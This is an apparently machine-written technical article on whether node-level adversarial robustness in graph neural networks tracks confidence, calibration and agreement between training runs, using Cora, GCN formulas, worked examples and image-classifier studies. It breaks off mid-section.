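# Adversarial robustness and model uncertainty in graph neural networks: whether they are linked, and how to test it

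## What is being compared: a node's robustness and the model's uncertainty about it

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for graphs, which are sets of nodes with edges between some of them. Examples of graphs include people linked by friendships, proteins linked by interactions, and papers linked by citations. One of the most common uses of a GNN is node classification, in which the model assigns each node to one of a fixed set of classes, using the node's own features and those of its neighbours.

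Researchers have mostly studied two properties of such a prediction separately. The first is robustness: some predictions flip when a single edge is added or removed, others only after many changes. The second is uncertainty, for which the usual starting point is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts. The two could plausibly be linked, with predictions that are hard to flip also having high and well-founded probabilities. Whether they are is an empirical question, but "linked" can mean several things, and each needs its own test.

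### A citation network and a model for it

Cora is a standard test case. Its nodes are documents, its edges are citation links treated as undirected, and each document's features record which of 1,433 words occur in it. The full network has 2,708 documents in 7 classes. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (*Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, 2024) kept only the largest connected part, which has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so each node has about four edges on average.

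Labels are scarce in this task. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled documents per class, 140 in all, and Zhang and colleagues trained on a tenth of the nodes. During training, the model receives every edge and every node's features, including those of the test nodes, but not the test nodes' labels. This is called transductive learning.

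The model that Kipf and Welling introduced, the graph convolutional network (GCN), computes a new vector for each node by mixing its current vector with those of its neighbours:

$$h_v^{(l)} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(W^{(l)} \sum_{u \in \tilde N(v)} \frac{h_u^{(l-1)}}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u\,\tilde d_v}}\Big)$$

Here $h_v^{(l)}$ is the vector of node $v$ after layer $l$, and $h_v^{(0)}$ holds the node's raw features. The sum runs over $v$ and its neighbours, $\tilde d$ is a node's degree (its number of edges) plus one, $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix learned in training, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. The sum is only loosely an average, because the weights need not add up to one. For a document with three citation links, $\tilde d_v = 4$, so its own features have weight 1/4. A neighbour that also has three links has weight 1/4 too, while a neighbour with 99 links has weight $1/\sqrt{4 \times 100} = 1/20$.

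A GCN usually has two such layers, so a prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away. The last layer leaves out the ReLU and produces one score $z_c$ per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model predicts the class with the highest probability.

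### Changing the graph

The GCN formula also shows why edges are a weak point. Adding one edge to the document with three links raises $\tilde d_v$ from 4 to 5, lowers the weight of the document's own features from 1/4 to 1/5, and adds the new neighbor's features to the sum. An adversarial change is an alteration of this kind, usually small, chosen because it produces a wrong prediction. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, treats adversarial robustness more generally as worst-case analysis, which applies even when no person is attacking the graph, and gives the example of gene interaction networks, which often contain spurious edges.

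Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, drew the distinctions that most later work follows. A structure attack adds or deletes edges, and a feature attack alters a node's recorded attributes, such as the words in a document. A direct attack manipulates the target node itself, whereas an influencer attack changes only other nodes and reaches the target through the mixing step. Some attacks target one node's prediction, and others target accuracy over a set of nodes, which requires a single altered graph that causes errors at many nodes at once.

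The timing of the attack also matters. An evasion attack changes the graph after training and leaves the model fixed, while a poisoning attack changes it before training, so the model learns from the altered graph. Evasion is the obvious setting for images. It is less obvious in the transductive setting, because the test nodes are part of the training graph, and Zügner and colleagues argued that a realistic attack must still work after the model is retrained. Zhang and colleagues mainly kept the model fixed, but they also retrained it on the altered graphs. Because retraining made the outcome less predictable, they required the attack to go past the boundary between two classes by a set amount, which took more edge changes.

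For a fixed model, a node's robustness has a simple definition. Its minimum budget is the smallest number of edge changes, additions or deletions, that flips its prediction:

$$\rho(v) = \min_{\delta} \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \quad \text{such that} \quad \hat y_v(G \oplus \delta) \neq \hat y_v(G)$$

where $\delta$ lists the edges to switch on or off, $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$ counts them, and $\hat y_v$ is the predicted class of $v$ in the original graph $G$ or the altered one. The counterpart for images is the input margin, the size of the smallest change to the pixels that flips the prediction. Finding the true minimum is a hard search problem, and an attack that succeeds with four edges proves only that the minimum is four or less.

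Zhang and colleagues, who proposed this measure for graphs, departed from the definition above in two ways. They allowed changes only to the target node's own edges, and they required a prediction that differs from the true label. *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020), a study of image classifiers, required one that differs from the original prediction. The two versions agree for nodes that the model classifies correctly, but the true-label version gives any misclassified node a budget of zero, however many edges it would take to change the prediction. The true-label version therefore ties robustness to accuracy by definition.

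### Confidence, entropy and disagreement between models

Confidence is the probability of the predicted class, $\hat c = \max_c p_c$. For example, Zhang and colleagues reported a model's class probabilities for node 352, a document in Cora. The model gave 0.8571 to the predicted class and 0.0550, 0.0361, 0.0215, 0.0133, 0.0130 and 0.0039 to the other six, so its confidence was about 0.86.

Predictive entropy takes all the classes into account:

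$$H(p) = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$ for seven classes, when all classes are equally likely. For node 352 it is 0.63. If the model had put the remaining 0.14 of probability on a single other class, its confidence would still be 0.86, but the entropy would be 0.41. Two nodes with the same confidence can therefore have different entropies, so ranking nodes by confidence can give a different order from ranking them by entropy.

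Neither number shows where the uncertainty comes from. The usual division, as Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification on Graph Learning*, set it out, is between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the data and stays however much of it one collects, and epistemic uncertainty, which more data or knowledge could remove. (They add that recent work disputes whether the split is so clean.) Confidence and entropy reflect the total, as Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks*, point out. To estimate the epistemic part, researchers commonly train several models and compare their outputs for the same node. One measure is the mutual information:

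$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$$

where $p_m$ is the output of model $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average over the $M$ models. Suppose that two models each give a node 0.5 and 0.5 for two classes. The average has entropy 0.69, each model has entropy 0.69, and $I$ is zero: the models agree that the case is a toss-up. Now suppose that one model gives 1 and 0 and the other 0 and 1. The average looks exactly the same, but each model alone has zero entropy, so $I$ is 0.69 and all of the uncertainty comes from the disagreement.

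### Calibration

High confidence is useful only if it corresponds to accuracy. A model is perfectly calibrated if, among the nodes to which it assigns confidence $c$, a share $c$ of its predictions are right. Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2022) write this condition as $\mathbb P(y_i = \hat y_i \mid \hat c_i = c) = c$ for every $c$ in *What Makes Graph Neural Networks Miscalibrated?*. A single prediction made with confidence 0.8 is either right or wrong, so checking calibration requires a group of nodes, whereas the minimum budget is defined for each node individually.

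The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the predictions into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the $N$ predictions:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here is the sum for 100 invented predictions in three bins of equal width.

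| Confidence bin | Nodes | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.33 | 20 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 30 | 0.50 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| above 0.67 | 50 | 0.90 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The ECE is 0.04 + 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.10. The model is under-confident in the two lower bins, where its confidence is below its accuracy, and over-confident in the top one. Over all 100 nodes, its mean confidence is 0.66 and its accuracy is 0.70, a gap of only 0.04, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. The absolute value in the formula prevents this cancellation between bins, but it also hides whether the model is over-confident or under-confident.

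### Three claims

With these definitions, the loose idea that robust predictions are more certain splits into three claims about the nodes of a trained model:

- **Claim 1 (confidence):** nodes with a larger minimum budget get higher confidence.
- **Claim 2 (calibration):** confidence is better calibrated on nodes with a larger minimum budget.
- **Claim 3 (agreement):** repeated training runs agree more on nodes with a larger minimum budget.

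In their work on images, Qin and colleagues treated mean confidence, ECE and variance across training runs as separate measures. They ranked the test images by input margin, divided the ranking into ten equal groups (robustness bins), and computed each measure for each group. People who cite such work often conflate the three, which is understandable because robust nodes would have high confidence, low ECE and low variance if they were easy for the model in every respect.

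But claim 1 can hold while claim 2 fails. Suppose a GNN gives a confidence of 0.60 to every node that one edge can flip, and is right on 60% of them. It gives 0.80 to every node that needs five or more edges, and is right on 95% of them. Confidence rises with the budget, as claim 1 requires. But the calibration error is zero on the fragile nodes and 0.15 on the robust ones, which is the opposite of claim 2. Someone who read a confidence of 0.80 as a 20% risk of error would overestimate the risk on the robust nodes, which is only 5%.

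This kind of under-confidence is a realistic worry for graphs. Hsu and colleagues trained GCNs on seven graph datasets and found that they were generally under-confident, except on the Coauthor Physics network. An image classifier they trained for comparison was over-confident.

The reverse can also happen. If the model assigns 0.90 confidence to every node and is right on 70% of the fragile nodes and 88% of the robust ones, its calibration error is 0.20 on the fragile nodes and 0.02 on the robust ones. Claim 2 then holds even though confidence does not vary.

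Claim 3 needs data of its own, because one trained model cannot show how much another would differ. Klabunde and Lemmerich (2022), in *On the Prediction Instability of Graph Neural Networks*, trained 50 copies of each model they studied, with the same data and settings but different random starting weights, and measured the disagreement

$$d = \mathbb E_{x, f_1, f_2}\,\mathbf 1\{\arg\max f_1(x) \neq \arg\max f_2(x)\}$$

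which is the share of nodes to which two copies assign different classes, averaged over pairs of copies. For GCNs on the Amazon Computers graph, accuracy was about 81%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, yet two copies disagreed on 10.5% of the nodes on average. Stable accuracy puts little limit on this number. Two models that are each right on 81% of nodes could agree everywhere, or disagree on as many as 38%, if they never err on the same node.

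Agreement between runs also depends on whether one compares predicted labels or probabilities. Qin and colleagues used the variance of the predicted probability, which can rank nodes differently from $d$. In a two-class problem, two runs that give a class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 predict different labels even though the probabilities are nearly equal, while two runs that give it 0.95 and 0.65 predict the same label even though the probabilities differ by 0.30. Agreement also doesn't imply high confidence or accuracy, since fifty runs can all give the same wrong class a probability of 0.6.

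### Nodes of one model, or several models

Claims 1 and 2 compare nodes within one trained model, and claim 3 compares them within repeated runs of one design. Much of the evidence on robustness compares models instead. Zhang and colleagues attacked 250 randomly chosen test nodes of Cora under three designs. Their attack used 330 edge changes in total against a GCN, 385 against SGC (a GCN without the nonlinear steps) and 507 against APPNP, a design that preserves more of each node's own features. That is about 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 changes per node, so APPNP is the most robust of the three by this measure. This result does not show whether the nodes hardest to flip within APPNP are also those with the highest confidence.

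The two kinds of comparison can give opposite results. For example, model A might have three nodes with budgets of 1, 2 and 3 and confidences of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, while model B has three nodes with budgets of 3, 4 and 5 and confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Within each model, confidence rises linearly with budget, so claim 1 holds in both. But model B is more robust and less confident than model A on average, and the correlation between budget and confidence across all six nodes is −0.2.

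## Why a link is expected, and why it can fail

Qin and colleagues gave the usual reason for expecting robustness and confidence to be linked. Both relate to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the two highest class scores are equal. If a small change can flip a prediction, the input lies close to the boundary, and a model should be less confident there. Qin and colleagues also extended this argument to calibration. Neural networks are often over-confident, so they may give inputs near the boundary too much confidence, and the easily flipped predictions would be the badly calibrated ones.

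The link between distance from the decision boundary and confidence is geometric, and it is exact for a linear model with two classes but not for most other models. The further step to calibration depends on models being over-confident. Hsu and colleagues found that GCNs are mostly under-confident, so this step may not carry over to graphs.

### Two classes and a straight boundary

Suppose that a model computes the gap between the scores of two classes as $g(x) = w^\top x + w_0$, where training sets the vector $w$ and the number $w_0$. It predicts the first class if the gap is positive and the second if it is negative. Changing the input by $\delta$ changes the gap by $w^\top\delta$, which is at most $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert$ in size (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). To bring the gap to zero, the change must therefore have a length of at least $|g(x)|/\lVert w\rVert$, and a change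 of exactly this length is enough if it points straight at the boundary:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{|g(x)|}{\lVert w\rVert},\qquad \delta^*=-\frac{g(x)}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

Any slightly longer change in the same direction flips the prediction. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) turned this formula into an attack on image classifiers. The algorithm replaces the network with a linear approximation at the current point, takes the step the formula gives, and repeats until the prediction flips.

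With two classes, the softmax depends only on the gap, so confidence is a function of the distance to the boundary:

$$\hat c(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-|g(x)|}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lVert w\rVert\,\rho(x)}}$$

Because $\lVert w\rVert$ is the same for every input, confidence and distance rank the inputs in the same order. For example, if $w=(3,4)$ and $w_0=-5$, then $\lVert w\rVert=5$. The input $(1,1)$ has a gap of 2, a distance of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.88, while $(2,0)$ has a gap of 1, a distance of 0.2 and a confidence of 0.73.

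A third class is enough to break this, even in a linear model. Each pair of classes now has its own boundary, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed that the distance to the nearest one is

$$\rho(x)=\min_{k\neq c}\frac{z_c(x)-z_k(x)}{\lVert w_c-w_k\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the predicted class and $w_k$ holds the weights of class $k$. The divisor differs from pair to pair, so the nearest boundary need not be the one with the runner-up class. Suppose the divisor is 1 for the pair A and B, and 4 for the pair A and C. One input has class A ahead of B by 2 and ahead of C by 2.4, so its distances are 2 and 0.6. Another has A ahead of B by 1 and ahead of C by 6, so its distances are 1 and 1.5. The first input has the higher confidence (0.82 against 0.73), but a smaller change flips it (0.6 against 1).

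### Nonlinear models: a bound but no ranking

In a neural network, the score gap changes at different rates in different places, so no single $\lVert w\rVert$ converts gaps into distances. What remains is an inequality. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving the input by a distance $d$ never changes the output by more than $Ld$. For the prediction to flip from class $c$ to class $j$, the gap $z_c-z_j$ must fall to zero, and if it can fall by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance, the flip needs a distance of at least the gap divided by $L_j$. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proved the resulting bound:

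$$\rho(x)\;\ge\;\min_{j\neq c}\frac{z_c(x)-z_j(x)}{L_j}\;\ge\;\frac{m(x)}{L}$$

Here $m(x)$ is the logit margin, the gap between the two highest scores, and $L$ is the largest of the $L_j$. Some versions of the bound use a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores instead of for the gaps. According to a theorem in *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (2019), the right-hand side must then also be divided by $\sqrt2$ when distances are Euclidean, because one score can fall while the other rises. A recent review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), still presents this type of guarantee as standard.

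The inequality gives each input a minimum distance to the decision boundary, but it doesn't rank inputs by their actual distance. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two inputs. For example, with $L=4$, input A could have a logit margin of 2 and lie 0.5 from the boundary, because the gap falls at the full rate of 4. Input B could have a margin of only 1 but lie 1 from the boundary, because the gap falls more slowly there. The lower bounds are 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and both hold. Yet a two-class model would be more confident on A, even though B is more robust.

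When $L$ is small, the bound implies that inputs classified with high confidence cannot be extremely fragile. For example, with $L=4$ and two classes, a confidence of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of 2.94, so the input must be at least 0.74 from the boundary. With $L=400$, the guaranteed distance at the same confidence is only 0.007. The bound does not rule out robust inputs with low confidence. With $L=4$ and a confidence of 0.55, the distance must be at least 0.05, but it could be 50.

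It is hard to prove that $L$ is small. Weng and colleagues noted that a constant valid for all inputs often gives a very loose bound, so they used the steepest slope within a ball around the input. This gives a tighter bound, but the guarantee cannot extend beyond the ball, and the slope differs for each input. The slope also has to be estimated, because computing the Lipschitz constant of a deep network exactly is NP-hard.

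Training a model for large logit margins does not necessarily make it more robust either. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) points out that this training may not increase the margin in the input space. The model's slope can rise along with the logit margin and cancel the gain.

The ranking would still hold if the slopes were roughly equal. Ngnawé and colleagues divided the network into a feature extractor and a final linear layer. They hypothesized that the two margins may rank inputs in the same order, a property they call margin consistency, if the extractor preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. The weight vectors in the final layer must also be equally far apart, or the problem with three classes returns. Ordinary training does not enforce margin consistency.

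### Rescaling the scores

Multiplying every class score by the same positive number leaves the highest score highest, on the original graph and on every altered version of it. The same edge changes therefore flip each prediction, so every minimum budget stays the same. In the Lipschitz bound, $m$ and $L$ scale by the same factor, so their ratio does not change. But confidence does change. With two classes whose scores differ by 1.2, doubling the scores raises confidence from 0.77 to 0.92, and halving them lowers it to 0.65.

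*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one number $T$, fitted on held-out data. For a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes, this cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. It did not make the model more robust, because dividing by $T$ leaves every predicted class the same. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proved that raising $T$ always increases the entropy of a prediction, and that no other linear correction of the scores is certain to preserve the predicted classes. Any other linear correction may therefore change the budget an attacker needs, as well as the probabilities.

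Training can have a similar effect. Guo and colleagues observed that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident. In the linear model, multiplying $w$ and $w_0$ by a constant greater than 1 raises every confidence without moving the boundary.

Rescaling has different consequences for the claims about confidence and calibration. With two classes, it preserves the order of the confidences, so the rank correlation between budget and confidence (claim 1) stays the same. Claim 2, that confidence is better calibrated on robust nodes, can switch from true to false. Here is an invented two-class example, in which every node in a group has the same score gap:

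| Group | Accuracy | Gap | Confidence | Calibration error | Confidence, scores doubled | Calibration error, scores doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile nodes | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.00 |
| Robust nodes | 0.82 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.13 |

Doubling the scores leaves the predictions, the accuracy and the budgets unchanged, yet claim 2 holds for the original scores and not for the doubled ones. An argument based only on distance to the boundary therefore cannot establish claim 2, because calibration also depends on the scale of the scores and on accuracy.

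With three or more classes, rescaling can change the order of the confidences. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, whose logits are $(-2,-3,-3)$ and $(0,-0.1,-3)$. At $T=1$ their confidences are 0.576 and 0.512. At $T=3$ they are 0.411 and 0.428, so the second input now has the higher confidence. A larger $T$ gives more weight to the number of competing classes and less to the lead over the nearest one. Rescaling divides both logit margins, 1 and 0.1, by the same $T$, so their order cannot change.

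### A node and its neighbours

On a graph, the change to the input is a whole number of edges, and the effect of one edge depends on how many the node already has. A simple illustration isolates this effect. Suppose there are two classes and each node has a fixed score, positive if its features favour the class that the model predicts for the target node and negative if they favour the other class. The model averages the scores of the target and its neighbours, $n$ scores in all, and the average $a$ is the score gap that goes into the softmax. An attacker may add edges to nodes that each have a score of $-b$. After $k$ additions the gap is

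$$\frac{na-kb}{n+k}$$

which is negative, so that the prediction flips, when $k > na/b$.

Let $a=1.2$ and $b=2$. A node with two neighbours has $n=3$ and $na/b=1.8$, so two added edges flip it. A node with 29 neighbours has $n=30$ and $na/b=18$, so flipping it takes 19 added edges. Both nodes have a confidence of 0.77 because their averages are the same. A third node has two neighbours but $a=2.4$, which gives it a confidence of 0.92. Four added edges flip it, since $na/b=3.6$. It is therefore more confident than the node with 29 neighbours but much easier to flip.

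Confidence depends on the average $a$, whereas the budget depends on $a$ times the neighbourhood size $n$. Among nodes with equal $n$, a higher $a$ means higher confidence and a budget that is at least as large, as in the linear model. Across nodes with different $n$, confidence and budget rise together if well-connected nodes also tend to have high averages, but the association can vanish or reverse if they tend to have low ones.

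The Lipschitz bound carries over if $L$ is the most that a single edge can lower the gap. The first added edge lowers it by $(a+b)/(n+1)$, and later ones lower it by less. With $a=1.2$ and $b=2$, the first edge lowers the gap by 0.8 for $n=3$ and by about 0.10 for $n=30$. A single constant for both nodes must be at least 0.8, which guarantees a budget of only two edges for either. Using each node's own constant raises the guarantee for the node with the larger neighbourhood to 12 edges, which is closer to the true 19. The unequal slopes that spoil the ranking in a nonlinear network therefore also occur in a model that only takes averages, because the nodes have different numbers of neighbours.

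Agreement between training runs (claim 3) need not follow the budget either. If retraining lowered every score by 1.3, both nodes with $a=1.2$ would have an average of −0.1 and change class, although one needs two edges to flip and the other 19. Retraining changes the weights that all the scores share, so it can shift them all together. Averaging over 30 scores reduces errors that differ between neighbours, but not an error common to all of them.

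If edges can also be deleted, the budget depends on more than the average score. Adding an edge lowers the sum of the scores by $b$, and deleting one lowers it by the removed neighbour's score. Suppose the node with $n=3$ and $a=2.4$ has a score of 0 itself and two neighbours with scores of 3.6 each. Deleting one neighbour and adding two hostile ones lowers the sum from 7.2 to −0.4, so three changes are enough instead of four. If all three scores were 2.4, the minimum would still be four, although the confidence is 0.92 in both cases.

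### What the normalisation of a GCN changes

A real GCN does not take a plain average. In a single GCN layer with two classes, the score gap of node $v$ is

$$g_v=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_v}}\sum_{u\in\tilde N(v)}\frac{s_u}{\sqrt{\tilde d_u}}$$

where $s_u$ is the contribution from the features of node $u$, and $\tilde d$ is again the degree plus one. The factor in front of the sum is positive and multiplies the whole gap, so it cannot change the predicted class on a given graph. It is a rescaling, but by a different amount for each node, so unlike temperature scaling it can reorder the confidences even when there are only two classes.

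Suppose that every existing neighbour has three links and every hostile neighbour has three, counting the new edge, so that $\tilde d_u=4$ for all of them. If all existing scores equal $a$, the gap is about $a\sqrt n/2$ for large $n$. The gap now rises with the number of neighbours, which it did not do under the plain average. The budget still rises roughly in proportion to $n$. The table compares the two rules for the three nodes above and a fourth, all with $b=2$ and additions only.

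| Node | Confidence, plain average | Budget, plain average | Confidence, GCN layer | Budget, GCN layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n=3$, $a=1.2$ | 0.77 | 2 | 0.75 | 2 |
| $n=3$, $a=2.4$ | 0.92 | 4 | 0.90 | 4 |
| $n=30$, $a=1.2$ | 0.77 | 19 | 0.96 | 18 |
| $n=30$, $a=0.6$ | 0.65 | 10 | 0.83 | 9 |

The normalisation restores the link for the first three nodes, which the GCN layer ranks in the same order by confidence as by budget. The fourth node is still out of order. Its confidence is lower than that of the node with $n=3$ and $a=2.4$ (0.83 against 0.90), but it takes nine edges to flip instead of four. This happens because the budget grows with the neighbourhood size, while confidence grows only with its square root.

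The neighbours' degrees matter too. If the node with $n=30$ and $a=1.2$ has neighbours as well connected as itself, the gap is $a$ again and the confidence returns to 0.77. Its budget falls to seven because the existing neighbours now have small weights, while the hostile ones, with three links each, have large weights. An attacker choosing between equally hostile nodes should therefore connect the target to the one with the fewest links.

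Kipf and Welling compared the accuracy of this normalisation with that of five other ways of mixing neighbours. On Cora, it reached 81.5%, and the alternatives reached 79.2% to 81.2%. Rules with similar accuracy can thus weight neighbours differently, and the example above suggests that they could also differ in how closely confidence follows the budget.

These calculations assume fixed scores, which a two-layer network doesn't have. A neighbour's contribution now depends on its own neighbours, and a new edge carries information in both directions. The hostile node moves the target towards the other class, but the target's features also enter the hostile node's vector and may weaken this effect. The new edge also raises $\tilde d_v$, which reduces the target's weight in the vectors of its existing neighbours, and a change can make the ReLU switch parts of a vector on or off. The effect of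 an edge therefore depends on which other edges the attacker has already changed, and $na/b$ no longer gives the budget. Even so, Zhang and colleagues found that budgets tend to rise with degree in two-layer GCNs.

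## What tests on image classifiers found

Qin and colleagues introduced the test that sorts inputs into robustness bins, which a later study applied to graphs. They used photographs from CIFAR-100, the ten-class CIFAR-10, and the much larger ImageNet. Their networks classified 91.4%, 79.2% and 77.7% of the test images correctly.

They estimated each test image's input margin with the Carlini–Wagner attack, measuring the size of a change by its Euclidean length (the L2 norm). The attack flipped every prediction, so every image received an estimate, which is an upper bound on its true margin. Each of the ten CIFAR-10 bins held 1,000 images. For each bin, they computed the accuracy, the mean confidence, the ECE and the variance over five training runs.

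On all three datasets, accuracy and confidence both rose with the margin, and confidence exceeded accuracy in every bin. The gap was generally widest among the fragile images, while the ECE of the most robust images was close to zero. The fragile images also had much higher variance between runs. These results support all three claims for ordinary image classifiers, except that the most fragile ImageNet images were relatively well calibrated, so the ECE on that dataset did not fall steadily from the first bin to the last. Qin and colleagues suggested that the larger training set and less overfitting might explain this.

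Part of the calibration result follows from accuracy alone. If a model is over-confident throughout a bin, the bin's ECE is its mean confidence minus its accuracy, which cannot exceed one minus the accuracy. Such a bin with 99% accuracy therefore has an ECE of at most 0.01. The CIFAR-10 network made only about 860 errors on 10,000 images, most of them in the fragile bins, so the robust bins could be only slightly over-confident. High accuracy does not limit under-confidence in this way, so the robust nodes of an under-confident GCN could be badly calibrated even if nearly all their predictions are right.

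### Softening the labels of fragile images

Qin and colleagues also used the input margin to change how a network learns. Ordinary training labels give a probability of 1 to the correct class and 0 to the others. Label smoothing moves a share $\epsilon$ of this probability to all $Z$ classes equally, so that the correct class gets

$$t = 1-\epsilon+\frac{\epsilon}{Z}$$

and every other class gets $\epsilon/Z$. With ten classes and $\epsilon=0.1$, the correct class gets 0.91 and the others get 0.01 each, which discourages the network from making predictions close to 1.

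Their method divides the training images into ten groups by input margin and gives each group its own degree of smoothing. It does the same with a held-out validation set. After every pass through the training data, the target for group $r$ changes according to

$$t_r \leftarrow t_r-\alpha\,(\mathrm{conf}_r-\mathrm{acc}_r)$$

where the confidence and accuracy come from the validation images at the same level of robustness. For example, if $\alpha=0.005$ and the fragile validation images have a mean confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 0.70, the target for fragile training images falls by 0.001. Over many passes, the groups in which the network is over-confident get softer labels. The training images' own confidences would not work for forming the groups, because a network can fit its training data so closely that nearly all of them approach 1.

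The table gives the ECE, in hundredths, for several methods that all use the WideResNet-28-10 architecture. The figures for single models are averages over four runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.49 | 6.11 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.80 | 4.26 |
| Label smoothing, fixed $\epsilon$ | 1.07 | 2.76 |
| Adaptive smoothing, one group | 1.23 | 2.65 |
| Adaptive smoothing, ten margin groups | 0.64 | 2.27 |
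| Ensemble of four ordinary models | 0.90 | 2.21 |

The first two CIFAR-10 figures are plausible, since *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (2022) gives 2.15 for the same architecture before temperature scaling and 0.93 after.

The ten-group and one-group versions both adapt the smoothing during training, so comparing them shows what the margin contributes. On CIFAR-10, adaptive smoothing with a single group lowers the ECE by 1.26, and dividing the images by margin lowers it by another 0.59, for a total of 1.85. On CIFAR-100, a single group accounts for 3.46 of the total reduction of 3.84. The remaining 0.38 is not much larger than the variation between runs, which had standard deviations of 0.31 with one group and 0.16 with ten. The ensemble did slightly better on CIFAR-100 without any attack.

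The margin helped more on corrupted images, such as photographs with added noise or blur. With ten groups instead of one, the ECE fell from 9.6 to 6.4 on corrupted CIFAR-10 and from 8.0 to 6.9 on corrupted ImageNet. On corrupted CIFAR-100, when Qin and colleagues ranked the training images by margins computed once, on an ordinary model, the ECE was 14.2, no better than the 14.0 from temperature scaling. Recomputing the margins during training made the ranking more accurate, and the ECE fell to 13.2. This improvement is some evidence that the margin itself carries useful information.

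But the experiment does not show that small margins cause over-confidence, because Qin and colleagues used the margins only to decide which labels to change. If ambiguous images tend to have small margins and also lead to over-confident errors, softening their labels would help even though neither problem causes the other. The experiment also does not show that the margin is the best way to choose the images, because none of the methods they compared grouped the training images by another measure of difficulty, such as disagreement between models.

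### Unusual images

There is evidence for a common cause of this kind. *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning* (Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot, 2019) compared five ways of scoring how well an image represents its dataset. One score was the distance to the nearest adversarial example, and two others were the mean confidence of an ensemble and the agreement among its members. The remaining two were how little the model's output changed after further training on held-out data, and how reliably models classified the image when privacy-preserving training prevented them from memorising rare examples.

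The scores correlated strongly overall on CIFAR-10, ImageNet, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing images). Typical images tend to be robust, and models tend to agree on them and classify them with high confidence. Carlini and colleagues also found that many outliers in CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST were ambiguous or misleading, and that several had wrong labels. In the calibration test, a wrong label makes a correct prediction count as an error, so if mislabelled images are concentrated in the fragile bins of a test set, the model will look more over-confident there than it is.

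The correlation between adversarial distance and confidence varied by dataset. On ImageNet, adversarial distance correlated most strongly with confidence and ensemble agreement. On the three smaller datasets, it correlated very strongly with stability under further training. Carlini and colleagues suggested that confidence is a better guide to adversarial distance on difficult tasks. On MNIST, models give most images a probability of at least 0.999, even when the label is wrong, so confidence can vary only slightly with an image's distance from the boundary.

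MNIST also provides a clear counter-example to claim 1. Classifiers assign extremely high confidence to images of the digit 1, but these images have small adversarial distances, so they are easy to turn into another digit. Similarly, a node whose few neighbours all favour the predicted class has a high-confidence prediction that is easy to flip.

Carlini and colleagues found a different kind of exception in training data. They looked for images that models classified with high confidence and ensemble agreement, but that lay close to the decision boundary and were difficult for privacy-preserving models. In the "shirt" class of Fashion-MNIST, these included shirts that look like dresses or shorts. The models had apparently memorised these images' labels. Confidence on training examples can therefore be high for reasons that do not apply to new examples, so a test of the three claims should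 use only test data.

### Margin consistency in adversarially trained models

Qin and colleagues studied networks with ordinary training, which small changes to an image can easily fool. Ngnawé and colleagues studied networks that had undergone adversarial training, in which the training set includes attacked images with their correct labels. They tested for margin consistency, which requires the input margin $\rho(x)$ and the logit margin $m(x)$ to give the same order for every pair of inputs:

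$$\rho(x_1)\le\rho(x_2)\iff m(x_1)\le m(x_2)$$

They proved that fragile inputs can be detected perfectly from the logit margin if and only if this condition holds. Perfect detection means that for every distance $\varepsilon$ there is a cut-off $\lambda$ such that the inputs with $\rho(x)\le\varepsilon$ are exactly those with $m(x)\le\lambda$.

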